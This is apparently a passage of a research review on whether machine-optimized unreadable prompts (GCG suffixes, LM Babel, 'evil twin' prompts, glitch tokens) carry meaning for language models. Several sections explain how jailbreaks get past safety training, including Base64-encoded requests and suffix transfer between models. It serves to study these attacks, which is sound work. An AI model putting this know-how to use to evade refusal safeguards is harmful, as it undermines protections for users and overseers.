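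The three model families that resisted best had all been trained with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the others had learned to refuse only by imitating examples. To study imitation directly, Meade and colleagues took Llama 2 7B before its chat training and fine-tuned it on answers from the finished chat model. The copy seemed almost as safe as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of the requests in five safety tests, compared with 0%. Yet GCG broke the copy within the first few steps of its search, and the original was much harder to break.

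Both models began as the same network, so they presumably had similar abilities to read an odd string, but they differed in how they had learned to refuse. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect strong refusal training more than a failure to find content in the trigger. The searches also often failed on the models they targeted. After 24 hours, two of the three triggers found on Llama 2 13B Chat had produced no harmful answers to the requests used in the search, so those two can't be used to test whether working triggers transfer.

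Meade and colleagues accepted that triggers sometimes transfer, but disputed that GCG reliably finds triggers that work everywhere. They reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5, saw little transfer to GPT-4, and stated that their results did not contradict those of Zou and colleagues. The journal version, more cautiously titled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), describes the triggers as "not consistently transferable".

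### Safety training covers mostly ordinary text

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) hypothesized that jailbreaks can work because safety training covers a narrower range of text than a model's original training. They called this mismatched generalization. Their main example was Base64, an encoding that turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". Large models had apparently learned to read Base64 from their training data, but their safety training probably contained few encoded requests. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered encoded requests of a kind they refused in plain English.

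A gap in training can explain the Base64 jailbreak only if the model can interpret the encoded text, since a model that could not interpret it could not have answered the question. Base64 text therefore carries usable meaning even though it looks like gibberish to most people, and it gets past safety training partly for that reason. This means the explanation doesn't clearly support the by-product view, even though it attributes the jailbreak to training.

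A GCG suffix is different because the request stays in English. The suffix might contain an instruction that the model can decode, or it might only make the prompt look unlike anything in safety training. Slight evidence suggests that unusual text alone can weaken refusals. *Baseline Defenses* moved the token boundaries in plain harmful requests, with no suffix, and the share that Vicuna answered rose from 6% to 11%. On Falcon it fell from 78% to 73%.

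*Jailbroken* offers another hypothesis, under which a suffix needs to convey even less. If a prompt gets a model to begin with "Absolutely! Here's", a refusal becomes unlikely, because few texts in its pretraining data follow such an opening with a refusal. GCG optimizes suffixes to produce this kind of opening, so a suffix may only need to trigger the first few words, without conveying anything about the rest of the response.

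These hypotheses remain unsettled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood".

### Tokens that models barely saw in training

Developers usually fix a model's vocabulary before training the model, and often use different data for the two steps. A string that was common in the first dataset may become a token but rarely appear in the second. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins investigated such "glitch tokens", which can make a model produce garbled or invented text.

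Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find undertrained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but appeared rarely or never in its training data. Training changes a token's embedding mainly when the token appears in the data, so unused tokens tend to keep embeddings that are close to zero or to one another. Land and Bartolo ranked each vocabulary by measures of this kind and took the most suspicious 2%. They then tested each of these tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token highly probable as the next one. If the model never gave the token a probability of at least 1%, they counted it as confirmed to be undertrained.

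| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The mismatch between datasets seems to explain much of the variation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different data, and it has about three times as many confirmed tokens. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a glitch token for GPT-J but not for GPT-2. GPT-NeoX, whose developers built the vocabulary from the same data they trained it on, has very few. Land and Bartolo could check their method directly on OLMo, whose training data is public, and their measures correlated closely with how often each token had appeared.

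Glitch tokens are the best case for the by-product view, because a model has had almost no chance to learn what they mean and its odd reactions to them are accidents. But they can't account for most unnatural strings. Llama 2 has 20 confirmed glitch tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000, so a random 20-token string would contain one about 1% of the time. A search could select them more often than chance would, as Melamed and colleagues suggest, but the rare tokens in machine-made prompts need not be glitch tokens, since a model may have learned a rare word well.

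### The opposite argument from image recognition

Researchers on image recognition had already argued over whether attacks exploit accidental flaws in a model. An adversarial image is a picture with pixel changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these changes use real patterns in the data, rather than a defect in the classifier, which was the obvious explanation. The paper called these patterns non-robust features. They help to predict the correct label, but people can't make sense of them and tiny changes to the image can disrupt them.

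In their main experiment, the researchers trained classifiers on images whose labels looked wrong. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a classifier classified it as a cat, then add it to a new training set with the label "cat", even though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier only on images like this and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

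*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that networks trained in this way classified new natural images well. A network should learn nothing useful from meaningless alterations, so the altered image of a dog must have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of cats. When the researchers removed non-robust features from the training images, the classifiers trained on them were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images.

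*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the mislabelled set. In one, the target labels were random, so only the non-robust features helped predict them. In the other, the visible animal also predicted the new label. If every dog was relabelled "cat", for example, a network could learn to call dog shapes cats, which would mislead it on ordinary photographs. Networks could still learn the non-robust features from this second version.

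This account also explains why attacks on images transfer from one network to another. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so an image that exploits those patterns should fool many of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) had already reported a single small alteration that fooled a network on most natural images and generalized very well to other networks.

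But the theory may not explain every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial images are "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network without adding or removing any feature of the data. People can also sometimes make more sense of adversarial images than the theory implies. In an experiment described in the 2020 paper on induction, people guessed the labels that machines had given to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of the images.

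The analogy fits some text triggers well. "Nobody" worked because it predicted contradictions in the training data, so Wallace and colleagues treated triggers as a way to learn what patterns a model relies on. Around the time of the first perplexity filters, *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reported that a model's internal numbers for a trigger lay close to those for the text the trigger was meant to produce, and to those for similar sentences that the search had not used. It hypothesized that triggers people read as gibberish are semantically meaningful to the model. These were initial findings, and closeness alone doesn't show that the model can restate anything or answer a question from the trigger.

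The analogy is weaker for jailbreak suffixes. In the image experiment, researchers could test the mislabelled training set against ordinary photographs with known labels. A suffix that makes refusal less likely has no obvious label like "cat" to check it against. Triggers also transfer unevenly, while image alterations transfer broadly, although differences in refusal training could explain some of that.

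Even for images, a feature in this sense falls short of usable meaning. A pattern of pixels that predicts "cat" lets a network choose a label, but that alone shows neither recovery nor correspondence. The nearest equivalent for text is to train a model on unnatural strings and test it on ordinary language, as Duan and colleagues later did.

### The dispute over DALL-E 2's hidden vocabulary

Before GCG, Daras and Dimakis (2022) made a stronger claim about gibberish. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* reported that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 seemed to have its own words. The prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds, and "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" sometimes produced images of bugs or pests. When the researchers joined the two with the English word "eating", they got images that they interpreted as birds eating bugs.

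If this held generally, it would nearly meet the standard of correspondence, since each part of the prompt would contribute separately to the picture. But Daras and Dimakis wrote that the prompts were often consistent in isolation and only sometimes in combination. A few striking pictures don't show how often combinations fail, and birds eating insects is a common enough scene that a generator might add the insects on its own. A better test would put the supposed word for birds into many unlikely scenes and compare the results with those for other invented words of similar length.

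The birds may also have a simpler explanation. "Apo" and "plo" begin the scientific names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). A generator that reads text in fragments and was trained on many captioned photographs of birds might respond to these fragments. The prompt would then carry some information about birds, but that information would come from real names, not a private vocabulary. The spelling alone is not enough to confirm this explanation.

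Even English words did not have stable roles in DALL-E 2. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) found that it could draw both senses of an ambiguous noun in the same image, apply one word to two different objects, or draw a word as an object while also letting it change the appearance of another. They were studying ordinary prompts and were not replying to Daras and Dimakis, but their results make it harder to infer a word's fixed meaning from a picture, because a word that reliably adds birds to an image may also change the image in other ways.

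## Gibberish that makes a model write a chosen sentence

In April 2024, Cherepanova and Zou chose a sentence, then used GCG to search for a string that would make a chat model write it. They called the resulting prompts "LM Babel". Daras and Dimakis had worked in the opposite direction, starting with strange words and looking at the pictures that came out.

These prompts are in one respect a better test of whether gibberish carries meaning than jailbreak suffixes are, because they contain no readable request. Whatever makes the model write one sentence rather than another must come from the gibberish or the model itself.

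A gibberish prompt that makes a model write a chosen sentence could work in two ways. It could be a message, containing information about the sentence that the model can interpret and use for other tasks, such as answering a question. Or it could work like a password, which is useful only for producing that one result.

### How often the search worked

The researchers took 800 target sentences from four sources, including Wikipedia and a set of harmful statements. They used four chat models from 2023: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. Every prompt had 20 tokens, and the search ran for 1,000 steps. A prompt succeeded only if the model wrote the target word for word.

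Vicuna 7B wrote 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and 81% of the harmful ones. The larger Llama 2 model wrote 30% and 42%. Harmful sentences were no harder to produce than harmless ones, and Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training has little effect on how models respond to prompts so unlike ordinary text. The rates alone aren't enough to establish this, because the harmful sentences may have been shorter or more predictable than the Wikipedia ones. An LM Babel prompt also contains no readable request for the model to refuse.

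Stronger refusal training probably doesn't explain much of the gap between these two models either. The gap is 39 percentage points for harmful sentences and 36 for Wikipedia sentences, which models aren't trained to refuse. Llama 2 may begin its replies in more predictable ways, which a prompt has to override before the model will write a line from an encyclopedia.

### Why random text was so hard to produce

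Targets were easier to elicit when they were shorter or more predictable. When the target was random text, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time.

We would expect that last result whether the prompts work as messages or as keys. A message would have to describe its target, and random text has no content to describe. Random text would also be hard to produce with a key, because a key has to single out one output from everything the model might write, and the less likely that output is, the more the key has to specify.

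A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. The amount of information needed to pick out a text y₁ … y_H, in bits, is about:

I(y) = −[ log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log₂ p(y_H | y₁, …, y_H₋₁) ]

One bit is a single yes-or-no choice. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most 20 × log₂ 32,000, or about 299 bits. The average perplexities that Cherepanova and Zou report for Llama 2 7B work out to 5.9 bits per token for natural prompts and 16.7 for random tokens. At those rates, an ordinary 20-token sentence needs about 118 bits and 20 random tokens need about 334. By this count, a 20-token prompt can carry enough information to specify the ordinary sentence but not the random tokens. In practice, a model uses far fewer than those 299 bits, which would explain why many ordinary sentences failed as well.

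The calculation treats the paper's perplexity figures as logarithms. Another table in the paper supports that reading because it contains values below 1. Perplexity can't be below 1, even for text the model predicts with certainty, but its logarithm can be as low as 0.

Later work on a newer model fits the same explanation. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole prompt with a single vector that did not have to match a real token, and adjusted it until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens from books but only 792 tokens of random words. Yet it removed a similar amount of the model's uncertainty in both cases, about 4,870 bits for the book text and about 4,540 for the random words. The amount of text a vector could hold depended on how hard the text was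 for the model to predict, whether or not it made sense.

A long enough token prompt can also make a model write nonsense. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, ran GCG on the Pythia models, a family of open models without chat training, and added tokens to the prompt whenever the search failed. They state that GCG could elicit any output, including random strings of 3 to 17 tokens. For these strings, and for sentences from news articles published after the models' training, the prompt was never shorter than the output.

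For almost half of the famous quotations, however, a prompt shorter than the quotation was enough to make Pythia-1.4B write it out. Schwarzschild and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had memorized them, since a prompt that short has to rely on text the model already stores. In one of their examples, adding the tokens "Iron imper" after the request "Give me a famous quote" made Llama 2 7B Chat produce a saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty". The two tokens identify the saying without containing all of it, although "imper" is also the start of its first word, and a person who knew the saying might take the hint.

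So a prompt can carry enough information to identify a sentence without describing it. One would expect the failures with random text whether the prompt works as a key or as a message, so they shouldn't be treated as strong evidence for either view.

### The model trained to forget Harry Potter

Cherepanova and Zou also tried to produce sentences about Harry Potter from a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The search still succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 66% for the original model.

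These results don't show that the model still knew the books, because the search was given the target sentence and adjusted the prompt until the model wrote it. If a search can make a model write random strings, it can presumably make a model write a true sentence about Harry Potter that the model no longer knows. The fall from 66% to 36% is consistent with the training having made these sentences less probable, so that a prompt had to do more to produce them.

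Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the forgetting in ways that avoid this problem. One test used an attack that pushed the model to answer affirmatively, without using any information about the correct answer. It drew out 57% of the Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50% after the training. The model also answered correctly when they asked the same questions in Russian. The answers in these tests had to come from the model, so they are much better evidence that it had kept the knowledge.

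### Regularities in the prompts

LM Babel prompts are not simply random, since those for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens with "wiki" in them. This is probably because web addresses and page markup containing "wiki" often appear near encyclopedia text in training data, so the token makes that style of writing more likely. This effect is something like the word's ordinary meaning, much as "nobody" led the models that Wallace and colleagues studied to predict a contradiction. But "wiki" fits millions of sentences equally well, so it can't determine which one the model writes.

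Prompts also shared about two tokens with their targets, far more than expected by chance. A random 20-token prompt and a 20-token target from a vocabulary of 32,000 would have only about 0.01 matching pairs on average. The average overlap doesn't show how much content the prompts borrowed, because a shared name could help convey the topic, while a shared comma or "the" would convey very little.

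Cherepanova and Zou then looked for regular patterns in the order of the tokens. They used conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is when the current one is known:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x)

Here x is a token, y is the token after it, and the sum covers every pair. If "York" followed "New" half the time and "Zealand" followed it the other half, the uncertainty after "New" would be 1 bit. If every token were drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, the uncertainty after any token would be about 15 bits. The uncertainty for LM Babel fell between that of random text and that of natural language.

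This shows some regularity, but it is weak evidence of grammar. Conditional entropy also falls when a search favours some tokens over others without putting them in any particular order. Shuffling the tokens among the prompts would give a better baseline than random text, because it would keep those preferences but destroy any order. The sample is also small. Eight hundred prompts of 20 tokens contain 16,000 tokens, while the vocabulary allows about a billion different pairs, so the estimates are meaningful only when compared with estimates from samples of the same size.

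LM Babel prompts had lower conditional entropy than random tokens but slightly higher perplexity, meaning the model assigned them lower probability. These results are compatible because conditional entropy compares the prompts with one another, while perplexity compares them with the probabilities the model learned in training. A set of strings can share patterns and still be very improbable to the model.

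Cherepanova and Zou also compared activations, the numbers that a model computes while reading, and found that those for LM Babel prompts clustered separately from those for other text. This could mean that the model handles these prompts in a special way, or only that the activations reflect how odd the prompts are.

Melamed and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with 17 open models. They trained simple classifiers on a small number of activations to tell machine-made prompts from natural ones, with high accuracy. But similar classifiers did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones. If that result holds up, the first classifiers were detecting something other than general oddness.

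The researchers then set the activations that best reveal a machine-made prompt to zero. They expected this to disrupt machine-made prompts more than the others, because small edits to the text do. In most layers, it disrupted both kinds about equally. These activations therefore don't seem to be a mechanism that only machine-made prompts need, which weakens the case for drawing strong conclusions from the clusters.

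### What happens when someone edits a prompt

Changing a single token broke more than 70% of the working prompts, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. This is the study's strongest evidence for the view that LM Babel works like a key rather than a message, since a message usually still makes sense with a word missing.

Only 3% of the prompts still worked without their punctuation, but this doesn't show that punctuation matters more than other tokens. Suppose that removing any one token leaves 30% of prompts working, and that each removal has the same effect regardless of the others. Removing any three tokens would then leave 2.7% working, so the 3% figure would be unsurprising if a typical prompt contained about three punctuation marks. Melamed and colleagues did later find punctuation to be especially influential, but showing that here would require a comparison with removing the same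 number of other tokens.

Requiring an exact match also exaggerates how fragile the gibberish prompts are. A small edit to an English request for a sentence about a town would often change the wording of the output, and the request would then fail this test even if the new sentence was about the same town. It would help to know whether the edited prompts still produced something close to the target.

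When Cherepanova and Zou measured how closely the outputs resembled their targets, most either matched word for word or had a similarity score below 0.7, with few near misses. If the strings worked as messages, a slightly garbled one should often produce a paraphrase of the target, so this pattern suggests that they work more like keys. In at least one exception, a failed prompt still produced output close to the target's topic.

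Part of the all-or-nothing pattern may come from how models generate text. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a wrong first word can lead the model into a different sentence even if the prompt still favours the rest of the target. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) saw this clearly in *Progressive Cramming*, when they repeated the experiments with single vectors. Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly when it was given the correct preceding text at each step, but only 0.4% when it had to continue from its own output. Nearly all the mistakes were in the first two tokens, and the model never recovered from them.

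An edited LM Babel prompt could fail in the same way. Measuring how much each edit raises the loss on the target would show whether the prompt no longer makes the sentence more likely at all or just no longer gets the model to start it. Until someone measures this, the 70% figure shows that the prompts are brittle, but not that an edited prompt has lost all its effect on the target.

### Why control is the only claim the study supports

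Cherepanova and Zou establish control, but not the other three claims about gibberish (equivalence, recovery and correspondence). Matching one output doesn't establish equivalence, because a readable prompt usually allows many replies, and one match reveals nothing about what else the gibberish makes likely. Writing out the target doesn't establish recovery, because the search rewarded exactly that. The edits don't establish correspondence, because they mostly broke the prompts.

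Short prompts can easily control a model's next token. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) found that a prompt of ten tokens or fewer could make the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage the model's first choice more than 97% of the time. Four or fewer were sometimes enough to do the same for a token that the model had ranked among the least likely. It is implausible that each of these prompts describes the token it produces.

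Tarasov and colleagues ran the closest test of the difference on newer models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3. They extended the target one token at a time, adjusting the vector at each stage until the model reproduced the text perfectly. Then they put the finished vector and the original text in the model's input and gave it standard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell moderately but consistently, whereas a harmless summary should have left it about the same. When the model had to write out its answers, it lost almost all of its ability.

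The vector was interfering with the model's work. It can't have hurt the model by leaving information out, because the original text was still there to read. When the researchers blocked the vector's influence in the model's early layers, the lost ability came back. They conclude that perfect reconstruction can come from "brittle steering rather than transferable semantics". In other words, a vector can make the model reproduce a text without carrying the text's meaning in a form the model can use for other tasks.

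I think this is good reason, though not proof, to believe that most of an LM Babel string triggers the output without carrying meaning, while a few tokens, such as "wiki" or a shared name, hint at the style or topic.

GCG has to build its prompts from tokens, most of which appeared in the model's training data, so LM Babel may interfere with a model less than these vectors do.

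## Unreadable prompts that behave like readable ones

A string that forces a model to output one sentence imitates very little of what a readable prompt does. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) aimed for a much closer match. They searched for unreadable strings that give a model's many possible replies about the same probabilities as an ordinary instruction does, and called such a string the instruction's "evil twin".

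The main experiment used Vicuna 7B and 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset for training chat models. For each instruction, Vicuna generated 100 replies, and GCG then searched for a different prompt that made those replies as likely as possible.

### Measuring how alike two prompts are

To compare a string p with the original prompt p*, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

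KL(p* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

Here d is a reply that the model writes after the original prompt, and E is the average over all such replies. Nobody can list every possible reply, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the average from n sampled ones:

KL ≈ (1/n) × Σ [ log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p) ]

Suppose the original prompt is "Name a primary colour" and the sampled replies are "Red", "Blue" and "Yellow". The table gives invented probabilities for each reply after the original prompt, after a garbled prompt that behaves like it, and after a string tuned by a search to produce "Red".

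| Reply | Original | Twin | String tuned for "Red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Yellow | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

For the twin, the differences in logarithms are 0.22, 0 and 0.69, which average 0.31. For the tuned string they are −0.67, 5.70 and 4.61, which average 3.21. A divergence of 0 would mean the two prompts had exactly the same effect. Taking the exponential of each average shows that a typical reply has become roughly 1.4 times less likely with the twin and 25 times less likely with the tuned string.

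The first term in the formula doesn't affect the search, because the original prompt's probabilities don't depend on the string. The remaining term is GCG's usual loss, summed over 100 targets instead of one.

This makes the password explanation less plausible. By the earlier estimate for Llama 2, a 20-token string can carry at most 299 bits, while specifying 100 unrelated sentences of that length would take about 11,800 bits. A short string can't specify 100 replies individually, so it has to give the model something the replies share, such as a topic and a type of answer.

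### The prompt about stars

One of the instructions was "Describe the star formation process." The researchers showed GPT-4 the replies and asked it to guess the prompt that had produced them. One guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. Starting from that guess, GCG found a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4.

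A typical reply was therefore about 80 times less likely after the garbled string than after the original, and about 12 million times less likely after the English question. These ratios are large because they cover whole replies. If the replies were 100 tokens long, each token would be about 4% less likely after the garbled string and 15% less likely after the question.

The divergence measures how likely the model is to give the particular replies that it gave to the original prompt, so a good explanation of star formation counts against a prompt if the original would rarely have produced it. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, take the example to mean that several models are more likely to give information about star formation after the gibberish than after the question, but the divergence doesn't show that.

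The full results include two more of GPT-4's guesses. "What is the star formation process?" had a divergence of 0.7, well below the garbled string's, while "Describe the process by which a star is formed" had 13.2. All three English sentences ask for nearly the same thing. Repeating the phrase "star formation process" apparently lowers the divergence a great deal, perhaps because replies often begin with that phrase. So a high divergence is poor evidence that two prompts differ in meaning.

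Across the 100 instructions, when GCG started from GPT-4's guesses, its strings came closer to the original than the guesses did 92% of the time. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, its strings came closer than GPT-4's guesses 54% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors GCG, because it could measure its candidates and keep the best, while the researchers picked one of GPT-4's five guesses for each instruction at random.

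### How much of the original survives

Many of the twins contain recognizable pieces of the instruction, even when the search started from arbitrary tokens rather than a readable guess. For "Calculate 7 times 5", the search found a string containing "Seven", "times" and "fünf", which is German for five. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", it found "Cuando" (Spanish for "when"), "nuclear" and most of a Russian word for "used". The search was rewarded only for making the replies likely, so it found these words because they helped. They seem to have roughly their ordinary meanings here, and someone who knew the languages could probably guess both instructions.

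The foreign words don't seem essential. When the researchers removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens and kept mainly pieces of English, the twins were about as close to the originals as before. Penalizing improbable text made the strings more fluent but usually moved them further from the originals.

Some searches failed. For the sentence "I started eating healthier", the divergence stayed near 24 whether GCG started from arbitrary tokens or from a guess at the prompt. Another prompt asked for the meaning of a quotation about seeing "not the waves but the hand of God". GCG got no lower than 36.8 from arbitrary tokens. Starting from a guess that already included the quotation, it reached 1.2 by leaving the guess almost unchanged. In at least one case the "twin" was readable, because GCG found nothing better than GPT-4's "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5."

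### Twins on other models

The researchers gave 100 twins they had found on Vicuna to other models, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply answered the original instruction. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Faithful answer | Partial answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (source) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
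| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

This is in some ways a better test than the divergence, because a good answer in different words counts as a success. Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna, the model used in the search, which is hard to explain if the twins exploit Vicuna's quirks.

Leftover English could explain much of this, though. All these twins started from GPT-4's guesses. One of them replaced "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI" and still contained "problem", "caused", "To use" and "AI". A capable model could infer the request from those words alone. Checking this would require a comparison with just the readable words, which Melamed and colleagues don't report. The models tested also date from 2023 and early 2024. In a 2025 follow-up, Melamed and colleagues made twins for newer models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5,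 but only for models with at most 3 billion parameters, and did not test whether the twins transferred.

In a separate test on the Pythia models, the search started from arbitrary tokens rather than a readable guess. The originals were sentences from HellaSwag, a test of how well models complete a passage. Twins found on the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on one with 6.9 billion parameters. Twins found on the larger model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest. Melamed and colleagues conclude that twins transfer well from large models to small ones but less well in the other direction. This may be because small models rely on crude patterns that larger ones stop using during training. These twins also matched their originals much less closely than the one about stars did.

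### Shuffling and replacing tokens

If a twin is a loose list of keywords, shuffling it should have little effect. Melamed and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each original and its twin, measured how far each diverged from its unshuffled version, and counted how often the original diverged more.

Shuffling the tokens moved the English original further than its unreadable twin in all 100 pairs on every size of Pythia model tested, and in 97% of pairs on Microsoft's Phi-2. These twins depended less on order than the English did, as a list of keywords would. On Mistral 7B, the original moved further in only 25% of pairs, so most twins there were more sensitive to order than the English. But shuffling tokens also breaks up words, so this sensitivity isn't good evidence that the twins have grammar. The researchers report no significant difference on Vicuna, although the figure for twins that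 started from GPT-4's guesses was 39%, with a 95% interval of 29% to 48%, which excludes 50%.

The other test replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with a special token for unknown words. Replacing a token usually changed a twin's effect more than the original's, and in several models nearly all of the twins' tokens had some effect. The researchers had expected a few important tokens and many that a model could ignore. The result counts against the idea that the garbled parts are just padding. However, an unknown-word token is also a strange input, and it may disturb a model in ways that an ordinary word would not. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried a large range of replacements and describe the result as "more nuanced".

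### Why the same answers need not mean the same content

The closest twins nearly reach equivalence, the second of the four claims about gibberish. Whether that amounts to shared meaning depends partly on how meaning is defined. *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (Liu, Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a prompt's meaning for a model is the distribution of texts that could follow it. Under this definition, two prompts would have the same meaning if the model gave every possible continuation the same score after either one. Liu and colleagues found that similarities calculated this way agree well with people's judgements of which sentences are alike, so the definition isn't arbitrary.

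Even on this definition, the twins have passed only part of the test. "Every possible continuation" includes a follow-up such as "Translate the request above into French", which a model with the content of the original should be able to answer. But Vicuna would almost never write that follow-up itself when asked about stars, so the sampled replies would almost never include it. A string could therefore have a very low divergence even if the model couldn't use it to translate the original request.

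Liu and colleagues also define the meaning of a string in the middle of a text by how likely the string is between every possible beginning and ending. Twins were not designed to do well on this measure, and they would presumably do badly because they are so improbable.

Prompts with different meanings can also produce the same replies. "What is 7 times 5?" and "How many days are there in five weeks?" could both get the reply "35" every time, so their divergence would be zero even though only one is about weeks. Longer replies reveal more about the question, so the problem is less serious for an essay on star formation, but it never quite goes away because the search uses only the replies.

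*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that replaces a company's hidden instructions to a model with vectors that keep the instructions' effect. The method aims to prevent anyone who steals the vectors from working out the original text. The model might still get the same content from the vectors, so success would not show that the content is gone.

### Different activity inside the model

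In 2023, Kervadec and colleagues looked beyond the replies to what happens inside two models from Meta's OPT family, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For each type of factual question, such as which continent a place belongs to, they compared prompts written by people, token strings found by AutoPrompt, and sequences of vectors that match no real tokens.

For the question about continents, one machine-made prompt put "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place name and worked better than "belongs to the continent of". The string contains a possible answer, "Antarctica", which may have helped if many of the places were there.

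The table shows averages for the larger model. Output entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

| | Human | Machine-made tokens | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 28.8 | 46.1 | 58.0 |
| Perplexity | 400 | 30,300 | – |
| Output entropy | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

The researchers then recorded which units in the network each prompt activated. They measured the overlap between two prompts as the number of units that both activated, divided by the number that at least one activated. The average overlap was 33% to 66% for prompts of the same kind and 13% to 26% for prompts of different kinds. A simple classifier could also distinguish the kinds of prompt using the activity in any single layer, even on types of question it had not seen in training.

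Human prompts that activated similar units tended to produce the same answers, with a correlation of 0.60 in the larger model. When human prompts were compared with machine-made token prompts, the correlation was only 0.13, so a prompt of each kind could produce the same answer without much sign of similar activity.

Kervadec and colleagues also looked at which words most strongly activated the units typical of each kind of prompt. For human prompts these were mostly ordinary words, while for machine-made tokens many were code, symbols and fragments. From this they suggest that only natural prompts use a properly linguistic part of the network, but their selection left only four units typical of machine-made token prompts in each model. The four in the larger model responded to many more ordinary words than the four in the smaller one, and the overlap between kinds of prompt tended to be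 higher. The difference between kinds of prompt may shrink as models grow, though two small models can't establish a trend.

They also ran the searches on copies of the larger model with random weights. The resulting token strings almost never produced a correct answer, so the prompts depend on something the model learns in training. Kervadec and colleagues think the pathways are an unintended side effect of training, but "more than a happy accident", because the same units respond across different types of question. That is compatible with the first part of the by-product view but does not settle the second.

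### Whether a different route rules out shared meaning

Prompts that produce different patterns of activity in a model do not necessarily differ in content. People can give a model a task by describing it or by showing examples, and both kinds of prompt are readable. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that the two methods rely on different, partly overlapping mechanisms in models such as Llama 3.1 8B. An unreadable prompt may likewise convey the same task as a readable one through a different mechanism.

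Kervadec and colleagues' experiment also lacked a comparison that would make the low overlap easier to interpret. Their human prompts were close paraphrases in English, which should activate many of the same units because they share words. A French prompt, or one made of examples, would show how much overlap to expect when the meaning is the same but the tokens differ. If the French prompt also overlapped with the English ones by only 20%, the figures for machine-made prompts would be unremarkable.

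Research on translations suggests looking for shared meaning in a model's middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, the internal representations of sentences with the same meaning in different languages become most alike in the middle layers. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that in the BLOOM models, the units for a given concept overlap across languages mainly in the middle layers and less in the final ones.

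Twins seem to show nearly the opposite pattern from translations. In the chat models that Melamed and colleagues tested in 2025, twins and originals looked similar in the early layers, less similar in the middle, and sharply more similar in the last few. This is better evidence against shared meaning than low overlap alone, because the two prompts differ most where translations are most alike, but it is still fairly weak. The translation studies compared activations directly, while Melamed and colleagues converted each layer's activations into predictions of the next token, and a middle layer may hold content that doesn't yet appear in those predictions. Running translated prompts through the same measurement would show whether they also become less similar in the middle.

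## What each token in a machine-made prompt does

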